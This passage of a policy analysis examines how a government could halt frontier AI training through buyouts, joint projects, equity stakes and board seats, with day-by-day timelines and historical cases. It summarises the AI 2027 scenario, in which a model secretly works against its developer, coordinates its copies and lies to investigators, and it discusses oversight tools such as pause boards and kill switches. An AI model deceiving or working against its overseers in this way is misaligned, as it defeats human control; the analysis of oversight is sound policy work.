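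Building a new lab could cost less than buying an existing one. Reed (2026) reports that the policy analyst Anton Leicht estimates a project run by a group of allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years. That might get them a frontier model, but it wouldn't let them see whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### What would not come with the company

The government can buy a lab's shares, but it can't make the staff stay. Paying employees for their shares might even make it easier for them to leave. Many hold shares, and according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), Anthropic's listing is likely to create thousands of paper millionaires. A buyout would give them cash and remove a financial reason to stay, except where the shares hadn't vested. Schneier and Sanders would then bring salaries into line with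 the civil service, whose ordinary pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, and let anyone dissatisfied go elsewhere.

Some staff would go to rivals, since California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. Money alone wouldn't be enough to replace them. jhallard points to Meta, which hired top researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but by early 2026 still hadn't regained its place among the leading labs.

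If researchers leave a lab after the government takes it over, how much their departure matters depends on what the government wants the lab for. It needs them badly if it wants to stay at the frontier. It could halt a training run without them, but it would lose the people who could tell it whether the halt was necessary. The researchers would also take their tacit knowledge to places where the government had no control.

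jhallard raises an objection to his own argument here. Labs are trying to automate their research, and a lab that depends on 15 executives would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. So the higher an index like Anthropic's climbs, the less damage resignations could do. A government could simply wait until a takeover had become easy. For stopping power, though, this is a dangerous plan, because the point at which the lab can manage without its researchers is close to the point at which a stop would be most urgent.

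The state would also not own all the chips that a lab uses. Labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, often under contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, and the state would take over those contracts and their bills. It could leave the rented chips idle for as long as it kept paying. If it gave them up to save money, the cloud company could rent them to a competitor. The stop would then free up computing power for another lab's research, much as OpenAI's own teams absorbed most of the chips that its Astra pause released in August.

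Labs abroad would continue even if the government halted the ones it owned. jhallard put the lead of American labs over Chinese ones at about seven months in early 2026, so a long halt could erase it. China's government has far more leverage over its companies than Washington has over American ones, but it too has reasons not to seize them. The Cairo Review expects it to keep steering private labs through rules, contracts and access to computing power, partly because a nationalized lab could lose its best researchers and slow down. Even an American-owned lab can be partly out of Washington's reach. Congress could take Alphabet's shares in DeepMind, but the lab's headquarters and many of its researchers are in London.

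### Would a crisis make it easier?

Supporters of nationalization can reply that all of this describes normal times. Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the labs as they fall, when they would cost much less. Prices do move quickly. According to The Paypers, prospective investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after a market fall on 5 November. The price recovered in the following weeks and briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

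A company's collapse can change the law as quickly as it changes the company's price. In February 2008, Britain's Parliament took three days to pass an act nationalizing Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that had depended on emergency public loans for five months. An independent valuer, required by law to assume that public support had ended, later decided that the shareholders were owed nothing. An American court might not accept such an assumption for a lab, but a bankrupt lab is the one case where the government could confiscate without payment, as Ackerman wants, and not breach the Fifth Amendment. While the shares are worth something, taking them without payment would be unlawful and would hurt more people than the oligarchs he has in mind. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that index funds, which hold many ordinary people's savings, will buy up to 30% of the shares in the offering by the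 end of the year.

A market crash probably wouldn't coincide with an acceleration crisis. A lab becomes cheap when investors doubt that its models will earn much, which is more likely when progress has disappointed. If its AI had suddenly taken over most of the research, its shares would probably soar once the news got out, so the state would have the most reason to buy the lab when it was most expensive. A serious accident could both lower the price and win over Congress, but by then it might be too late for a stop.

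The Cairo Review lists four developments that could bring hard nationalization closer: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, heavy military dependence on the labs, a shock from abroad, and a training run or jump in ability that officials learn about too late. The last is nearly identical to the hypothetical case of the 60% index.

### Day 0 with a government that wants to own the lab

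Suppose someone at the lab calls Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, on day 1, and the president decides to take over the company. The run is still due to start on day 14.

| Route | Earliest binding order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | About day 14 | The run may have started |
| Defense Production Act | Within days | It may not cover a stop |
| Seizure by executive order | Day 1 or 2 | A court will probably reverse it |
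| The state already owns the lab | Day 1 | Officials still depend on the staff |

The date for an act of Congress is based on the 2008 bank rescue, when 13 days passed between the Treasury's first draft and the president's signature. That was very fast by American standards, even though the House voted down the first version. Less urgent transfers take years. At the end of 1973, Congress passed the law that led to Conrail, which took over the bankrupt railways of the Northeast. It began running trains in April 1976, and the largest dispute over compensation lasted until about 1981.

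The quickest way for a government that owns nothing on day 0 to take over a lab is to seize it by executive order. Officials could forbid the run on day 2, but they would still have to find out whether the 60% was real. If that took 11 weeks, as METR's work at Anthropic did, they would have an answer around day 78. At the pace of the *Youngstown* case, the Supreme Court would have returned the lab to its owners around day 56, so the company could start the run about three weeks before officials had their answer.

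A state that had bought the lab years earlier would have no such deadline. It could halt the run on day 1, keep it halted, and have its own people examine the records for as long as they needed. But the purchase would have cost roughly a quarter of a year's federal budget and given the state this power at only one lab. If a rival's index had also reached 60% that week, the government would have no more right to see that figure than it has now.

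## What would a joint public-private project give the state?

A joint project would bring several labs under the same rules without the state having to buy any of them. The companies would keep their staff and shareholders. In return for money, computing power or protection, they would sign contracts that let the state set the security rules, see the work and take part in the main decisions.

The companies would still hold the residual rights, but the contracts could name a body to settle issues nobody foresaw. The state's power would then depend on who sat on that body, what information they could see and how they voted.

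### Where the idea comes from

The current debate started with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he later founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. The Pentagon would deal with the venture much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

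Aschenbrenner wants a joint project mainly because he thinks no company can keep out Chinese spies and no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also wants the project to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety. He imagines officials who can't tell whether the next system is safe and are considering delaying its training by three months when they hear that China has stolen the current one. He doesn't say who would decide whether to delay. He suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials, and complains that hardly anyone has thought about what the chain of command should be.

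On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar project its top recommendation. MeriTalk reports that it wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had largely left the details to the executive branch. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to set up and secure such a project, warned that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab.

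### What Washington has done since

Congress hasn't set up such a programme. The closest in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and which the Department of Energy leads. The White House has compared it to the Manhattan Project. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the historian Adam Tooze calls the comparison unhelpful, partly because the main actors in AI are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest rather than scientists, soldiers or officials. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the government started and oversaw the atomic project and understood the science. This difference matters more for the state's ability to stop AI.

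Genesis is a large programme for using AI in other sciences. Its director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that people overlook that it is "AI for something" (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Federal agencies had committed over $5 billion by July 2026 (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026), and the programme had 297 projects in the first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Its partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

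So Genesis isn't the project the commission wanted. The labs supply tools and computing power to government scientists, but nothing announced so far gives those scientists a say in how the labs train their models. An official in the programme might learn how much Claude speeds up fusion research without learning how much it speeds up research at Anthropic. The programme's classified AI development at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, could come closer to what the commission wanted, but *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) gives few details about it.

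Officials can also hold back a finished model without a joint project. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Those restrictions concerned who could use the models and didn't give officials a say over the next training run.

### A committee of officials and managers

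AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes how a joint body might come about. They present it as a forecast, not a recommendation. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain works under a Pentagon contract that requires security clearances. The clearance process pushes out people who sympathize with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. Months later, the remaining safety researchers find signs that Agent-4, OpenBrain's best model, is working against the company. They ask managers to stop using the model, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

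Someone then leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the outcry, the White House expands the contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several officials. The safety researchers brief this committee directly, and less worried colleagues argue the other side. Officials can now hear the evidence and question the people who produced it, but only after a leak that the clearance rules had made less likely.

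The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. A majority can order a halt, and a later majority can presumably lift it. The scenario doesn't say how many of the ten members are officials. Four officials would need two votes from the company to stop anything. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest, so the staff keep a good deal of authority.

Even then, the committee doesn't shut Agent-4 down right away. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that the model's copies use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies, and only then have enough evidence to switch the model off. The scenario's other ending branches off at the committee's vote, when the same people with the same evidence decide to carry on, and the AI eventually kills everyone.

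### A project that any engineer can stop

The most detailed rules come from Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). She takes no position on whether the US should centralize AGI development, but asks how to make centralization less dangerous if it happens. The government would directly control the project she describes, though it could be a defence contract, with many of the labs' employees working as contractors. She says the Defense Production Act might let the president direct so much computing power to the project that no one else could train frontier models, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this.

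The report says the project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, stay willing to give up the race, and plan for the world after AGI. The abstract mentions four priorities, but the report gives only these three. The report also lists seven safety features: reporting rules, pause rules, a board with binding powers, auditors and risk monitors, a division that tracks rival countries, research on verifying treaties, and limits on automated research.

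Technical staff would have to report at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Their reports would go to the Board, named officials, the auditors and the risk monitors. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel like CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The Board would also have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and people, so its members could look for evidence that nobody had written down.

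Any technical employee who feared an imminent disaster could halt a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the order. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff might have to justify the halt to the auditors and risk monitors within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the Board and a senior official a few hours later. The president could also order a halt.

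If staff halted a run, only the Board could decide to resume it, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority. One of her models for the Board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. If the Board had five members and required a two-thirds vote, four would have to agree, so two members could keep a run stopped. She leaves open whether the Board could lift a halt that the president had ordered.

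The checkpoints may matter more than the halts. Staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe, before the project could start a large training run, move on to later training, use a model internally or give it more permissions. A supermajority of the Board would have to accept the safety case. If nobody could tell whether a run was safe, it wouldn't start, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

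The project could also be stopped for a long time. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that watertight safety cases for much more capable systems may be impossible for now, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A president who had founded the project to beat China might not accept a Board that paused it for this reason.

### A project with nine founding countries

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, proposes that governments share control of the project. The plan is based on Intelsat, the treaty body that several countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would restrict frontier training elsewhere.

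Under the draft treaty, members would need approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations outside the project, and would have to accept checks that the resulting model couldn't automate much AI research. The treaty gives governments no comparable right to inspect the project's own contractor. They could presumably write one into the contract, but under the current draft they would see more evidence that AI is speeding up from outside labs than from the contractor.

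The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules. The remaining 23% would be for sale, but companies that bought shares would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

Pausing isn't on the list of major decisions. If it counts as an ordinary decision, the US could order a pause alone, and the other members couldn't order one without the US. The other members might be able to avoid this by writing rules for pauses into the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote.

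The leaders of every founding country would also have access to a cruder method, kill switches in the project's data centres. Forethought wants these mainly to stop the US from seizing the project, but a founder such as New Zealand could use one to end a training run that alarmed it. The treaty has no rule on when a founder may do so or who may switch the machines back on. If it were technically feasible, the founders would also hold parts of each encrypted model, and six of them would have to agree to unlock it, so four could prevent its use.

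The draft treaty's voting rule is worded differently from the main proposal's and omits the separate count of founders. This could let the US make every major decision alone. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the US would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, which is just over the required two-thirds. However, the main proposal gives the US 52% of votes, which would rule this out, and Forethought expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

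### Would one project be easier to pause?

In a July 2026 open letter reported by Fortune, staff at several labs warned that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier. A single project would be such a tool, at least within one country. According to jhallard, American labs overtake one another within weeks, so a lab that pauses alone for two months will probably fall behind another American lab. A project that included them all could pause for two months and still be ahead of the Chinese labs, which were about seven months behind in early 2026.

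At their current pace, Chinese labs would need those seven months to catch up. If AI doubled the speed of their research too, they would need only three and a half, and if they stole the model, they would catch up at once. How long a project can stop without losing its lead therefore depends partly on its security.

Forethought would extend the lead by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. It admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks being able to stop and start justifies that. This is true only if the project does stop, because otherwise it reaches the dangerous stage earlier without any benefit.

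There are good reasons to doubt that the state would stop. The commission's recommendation was about racing. Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force argues that the risks grow when the US isn't ahead in AI, according to InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026). When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Officials who think this way would want to protect a seven-month lead. A single project would also apply a bad decision to everyone, whereas a cautious lab can stop its own work if the labs are separate.

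Pooling probably reduces what is lost by pausing without making anyone more willing to order a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to address this unwillingness by separating the people who assess China's progress from those who build the models, since builders might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. She also wants a national laboratory to develop ways to check that other countries have stopped, because a pause longer than the country's lead would require an agreement with them. Convincing prototypes of one chip design for enforcing such an agreement might take about 18 months of concerted work.

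A pause inside the project would also have to be broad. If the Board halted only one model, other teams would probably use the freed chips, as they did at OpenAI in August.

### Day 0 inside Hastings-Woodhouse's project

Suppose the American labs had joined her project years ago, with a five-member Board and a two-thirds rule. When the index reaches 60%, the Board hasn't yet voted on the day-14 run.

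| Day | What happens | The run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff report the 60% to the Board, officials, auditors and risk monitors | Waiting for approval |
| 1 | The Board checks the figure against its limit on AI speedup | Waiting |
| 14 | Staff can't yet explain the 60%, so the Board rejects their safety case | Doesn't start |
| About 78 | The risk monitors finish checking the records, if they take 11 weeks as METR did | The Board votes |

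The Board learns of a jump in research speed on day 0 only if such jumps are on the list of things that staff must report at once. They probably would be, because Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how much internal models may speed up the work. Otherwise, the Board might not find out until the next quarterly report, up to three months later.

She gives no number for the limit. Suppose the Board had set it at twice the normal speed. By the simple calculation used earlier, an index of 60% is over that limit and 50% would be right at it. So if easier tasks or generous grading had added ten points to the index, the project might not have broken the rule. The Board could restrict the model's use in research while the monitors checked whether the index was inflated. Halting only the day-14 run would leave the current model working at the same speed.

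Waiting until day 78 would delay the run by 64 days, or about two months. If the project had a seven-month lead and its rival kept the same pace, it would still be five months ahead. A president who wanted to start sooner would have to persuade four of the five Board members. If the 60% had appeared at a formerly rival American lab, the same Board would have received the report.

None of this would help a president who first thought of a joint project on day 1, because the Board would need an act of Congress and the companies would need contracts. Even Genesis, which had willing partners and no power over the labs, took eight months to get from the executive order to its first selected projects, announced in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

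## What do state seats and shares in a company give the state?

A government could become a part-owner of each lab, with votes and perhaps board seats, while the managers keep running it. A joint project, by contrast, needs a contract with every company that joins. The US government is getting used to holding shares. Since the start of President Trump's second term, it has announced 43 deals involving stock in private companies or rights to acquire it, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

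### Half of every large AI company

A U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would go much further. It would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, paid in newly issued shares, until the government held 50% of every class of their stock. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, so an investor who had owned 10% would be left with 5%. The government would pay nothing, unlike in a full takeover with compensation, though shareholders would surely argue in court that the tax was in effect a taking.

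A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage and vote the shares. The president would choose the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to the same party.

Before the bill came out, Sanders promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board" in his newspaper article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The bill's wording is looser, letting the commission fill as many seats as its shares entitle it to, which might be all of them. In many companies the candidates with the most votes win, and some shareholders never vote. If holders of 90% of the other shares voted in a contested election, the commission's 50% stake would give it 50 votes out of 95, so it could elect every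 director. Under different election rules, it might get far fewer seats.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes him as wanting Americans to have "the ability to slow it down". But the bill contains no right to enter a lab, read its internal records or halt a model. The commission would have to do these things through its votes and directors.

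Another clause could hinder a joint pause of all the labs, which is the most useful thing that half-ownership of each might allow. The commission may not use its votes in competing companies in ways that coordinate their competitive conduct. Telling two rival labs to stop training in the same month could easily count as coordination. American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, doubts that anyone could enforce the clause when all the government's directors have the same goals. It may be right, but a lab that didn't want to pause would have a good reason to sue.

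### A payout that shrinks when a lab stops

Sanders' office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. The commission that is meant to slow AI down would also send out these payments. If it halted frontier training and the value of its shares fell by 20%, the annual payout would drop to $280 billion, and each person would get about $200 less.

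The commissioners wouldn't lose money themselves, because the bill bars them from holding AI shares. But Congress would have to approve the payments each year and also supply the names of new commissioners, so it could pick people reluctant to upset voters.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares, so its payments to the public would depend on dividends. A company has to pay the same dividend on the other half of its stock, so the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year for the public to receive $350 billion. Anthropic's profits are still tiny by comparison. A commission that wanted to deliver $1,000 a person would need its companies to become far more profitable, and for the labs that probably means building better models and selling more of them. The bill requires the commission to promote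 both public safety and financial solvency but doesn't rank them.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government can't stay neutral towards companies it partly owns while also taxing, investigating and buying from them (reported in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Even without shares, the US government has a milder version of this problem, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in federal tax. Owning half the stock would make the problem much worse.

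*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes dealing with the conflict by making the state a passive owner. A separate fund would hold the shares, with capped or suspended votes, and independent regulators would handle safety. This seems a sensible way to share the gains. But the state would give up the influence Sanders wants it to have through its votes, so any power to stop a lab would have to come from the regulators.

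### What smaller stakes bring

OpenAI has suggested a passive stake of this kind. In July 2026 it was in talks about giving the government 5% of the company, worth nearly $43 billion at the time, according to the news site SAN. The offer did not include the board positions that Sanders asked for, as Chivers (2026) notes in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every large American developer to put the same share into a public fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would spread ownership further by letting investors all over the world buy in.

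The US government's stake in Intel shows how little even a large shareholding can give the state. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion and became its biggest shareholder. It took no board seat and, according to Intel's announcement of the deal, got no special rights to information. It also promised to back the sitting directors in board elections, so it can't easily use its votes to replace managers it distrusts. Shareholders are challenging that promise in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*.

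A company can also gain influence over the government. During Intel's negotiations, a Commerce Department lawyer urged its board to consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration, according to company notes reported by WIRED and cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?* A lab that gave the government a 5% stake might hope for similar friendship when officials decided whether to investigate it.

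The U.S. government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto some company decisions, such as moving its headquarters or closing certain plants. The government got the share in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. It has no financial stake but can appoint one director. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois, after the commerce secretary warned that Trump would use the share.

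The government didn't need inside information for that, because the company had told its workers about the plan. It is much easier to start a training run quietly than to close a steelworks quietly. A golden share in a lab could still require government consent for every run above a certain size. But it would cover only the decisions that someone thought to list, which is the weakness Hart's theory predicts. A lab could put thousands more copies of an existing model to work on research without starting a run that needs consent.

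On 29 October 2026, Canada announced that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in the AI developer Cohere. Rieger (2026), in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*, puts the valuation at nearly C$36 billion, so the full investment would buy around 4%, although Ottawa hasn't published its percentage. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of "a seat at the table", but BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake* describes regular reports about jobs and investment in Canada. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* says that Cohere also promised to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government might learn more about Cohere's models from that work than from its shares.

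| Arrangement | State's share | Inside information | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% | Through directors | Over shareholder votes, and perhaps in the boardroom |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | No | No |
| Intel | 9.9% | No | No |
| U.S. Steel golden share | No financial stake | Through one director | Over listed decisions |
| Canada in Cohere | About 4% | Jobs and investment | None announced |

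The Trump administration's talks about taking stakes in AI companies haven't produced any terms, so for now they give the state neither information nor a veto. When TIME asked Trump about the idea in an autumn interview, he said "I might" and defended the Intel deal, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had reportedly held no such talks as of July.

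Sanders' bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it (Munis 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The next Congress may be friendlier. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto would take 290 and 67 (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Since Trump likes owning shares and dislikes binding rules, a passive stake looks much more likely than one with the power to slow AI development.

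### What a director sees and may do

A director appointed by the state would learn more than a passive shareholder, but mostly what managers put in the board papers. Those papers might include a summary of the R&D Automation Index, but almost certainly not the logs and work records behind it.

She could ask for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a director may inspect a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to her position, which is a much wider right than an ordinary shareholder has. But she has to know what to ask for, and if the company refuses, she has to go to court. She also needs time. Surveys suggest that directors of large American companies spend about 250 hours a year on the job. METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic, which would be 440 hours for one person working full-time.

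A director owes her duties to the company and its shareholders, no matter who appoints her. A director of an ordinary corporation who voted to give up a lucrative training run because the White House wanted it stopped could face a lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, so a vote to pause for safety would be easier to defend there. The Sanders bill would go further by letting the government's directors put public safety ahead of profit and shielding them from liability for doing so.

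The bill doesn't settle whether those directors could tell the commission what they learned. Board information is normally confidential. Delaware courts have sometimes let a director share it with the investor who appointed her, but here the investor would also be the company's regulator and possibly its prosecutor. If her interests and the company's clashed openly enough, the other directors could form a committee without her and keep its papers from her.

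She would also have only one vote and no right to give orders to staff. Even on the equal board that Sanders promised, the state's directors could block a new proposal far more easily than they could stop work already under way. Suppose five of ten directors represent the state. If the company needs the board's approval for a new data centre, a 5–5 tie blocks it. But if managers can start a training run without asking the board, the state's directors have to propose a halt, and a tie defeats the proposal. So the state's power over training runs depends heavily on whether the company's rules require the board to approve each large run beforehand.

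### Three boards with state directors

When Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, the government took $7 million of the bank's $35 million in stock, and the president could appoint five of its 25 directors. In 1833, several of these government-appointed directors reported to President Andrew Jackson that the bank was keeping them away from its important business. The charter required at least seven directors for a board meeting, but a committee with no government directors made many of the largest lending decisions.

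The seats were of some use. The government directors worked out from the expense accounts that the bank had spent about $80,000 in two years on printing, much of it for material defending the bank against Jackson. The bank's managers regarded them as spies, which was partly fair, since Jackson was trying to destroy the bank and wanted evidence. But a lab's managers might well see a state director the same way. And Jackson defeated the bank by having the Treasury stop depositing federal money there, which he could have done without any government directors.

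The German state of Lower Saxony had a stronger position at Volkswagen. It holds 20% of the votes, and major shareholder resolutions need more than 80%, so it can block them alone. It also has two of the 20 seats on the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. The state's premier, Stephan Weil, held one of them in 2015. Volkswagen had for years been selling diesel cars, about 11 million in all, with software that recognized an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Weil said he learned of the fraud from the media, after American regulators made it public that September.

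The directors had nothing to report. Confidentiality would not have stopped them, because German law lets directors whom a public authority has put on a board report to that authority, whose officials must then keep the information secret. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the excess pollution in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment. Outsiders couldn't test a model this way if the lab never released it, so withholding information from a director matters more at a lab than at a carmaker.

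Weil let Volkswagen check a speech about the scandal before he gave it to the state parliament, and he later had to defend that decision. He said the check was meant to avoid legal mistakes. His position was still awkward, because he answered to voters while sitting on the company's board.

China gets more from a much smaller holding. In April 2021 a state-backed firm took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese unit, which holds licences for the video app Douyin, reportedly for about 2 million yuan (some $300,000). The stake let the firm appoint one of the unit's three directors, and it chose an official from the internet regulator. He can presumably report what he hears to his colleagues there, and the unit's managers know that the regulator can punish them.

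The seat probably gives the regulator earlier and better information, but the state doesn't need it to stop ByteDance. In 2018, three years before the state had any shares, regulators ordered the company to close a popular joke app, and it did. The state's director has one vote in three, and that vote carries a lot of weight because the director's employer can shut the business down anyway.

### What would make a seat effective

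A seat that joined evidence and stopping power would need three rights that ordinary directors don't have.

A state-appointed director, or technical experts working for her, could have direct access to staff and data, reading logs and questioning researchers without a manager in the room. The Sanders bill frees the commission from civil service hiring rules but caps staff pay at a rate that is now about $185,000, which could make those experts hard to hire.

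The company would also need a duty to tell the director at once about certain changes, such as a large jump in the share of research that a model leads. Without that duty, she would have to wait for the next board meeting, as Volkswagen's directors did. She would also need permission to tell named officials, who could be bound to secrecy as in Germany.

Finally, she would need a veto that she could use alone. Under commitments that OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025, a safety committee of its nonprofit's board can already halt the release of a model. A state director's veto would also have to cover training and internal use, and last long enough for someone to check the evidence. Ninety days would be enough for a review as long as METR's.

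Staff might tell her less once she could stop their work, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, so the right to inspect records herself would matter more than the duty to report. A president who wanted the run to go ahead could also try to replace her, unless the law protected her as the bill protects the commissioners.

None of the three rights depends on how many shares the state holds. The government got none of them with its 9.9% stake in Intel, though Intel could have granted all three with a 1% stake.

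### Day 0 with a state director on the board

Suppose the government appointed one of the lab's ten directors, and the index reaches 60% on day 0. The chief executive briefs the board on day 7. The state director asks for the underlying records and proposes a delay. Her colleagues point out that no rule has been broken and that a rival is close behind, and they outvote her nine to one. The run starts on day 14. She may breach her duties by calling the Super Intelligence Force before then, and the Force couldn't order a halt anyway.

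With five state directors, the vote would tie 5–5, and the run would still start unless it needed the board's approval. If the state held only a passive 5% stake, it would find out when the public did, around day 18.

A golden share that covered large training runs would let the government refuse consent on day 13. But if nobody had told the government about the 60%, it would probably consent, because the request would look like any other.

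A director with all three rights would hear about the jump on day 0 or day 1 and could stop the run that same day. If her experts were as quick as METR, they would finish checking the records around day 78, with almost two weeks of her 90-day veto left. If they found the jump was real, she would have to persuade someone to extend the stop while the lab's rivals carried on training.

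## What happened when one public body held both the evidence and the power to stop?

Even a state director with her own experts and a veto would be an outsider at a private company. With other dangerous technologies, governments have gone further by giving one public organization both the technical evidence and the power to halt work. The US Atomic Energy Commission, NASA and the Soviet nuclear industry all had both, and each buried or neglected serious warnings. The US Navy's reactor programme also had both, and by the Navy's account it has never had a reactor accident.

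### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1947 until the start of 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear weapons program and oversaw nuclear power. A 1954 law required it to both encourage the use of nuclear power and regulate its safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. Private utilities owned most of the power reactors, but they needed the AEC's permission to build and run them. The AEC also paid for research into how reactors might fail. But contractors employed most of the people who did its technical work. In 1969 the agency had about 7,200 employees and its contractors had about 125,000, according to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history that the agency's successor sponsored.

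In 1964 a congressman asked the AEC to update its 1957 study of the worst possible reactor accident, which had estimated up to 3,400 deaths. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory redid the calculations for a much larger reactor, because utilities were now ordering larger ones. They concluded that an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania, and one of their estimates put the deaths at 45,000.

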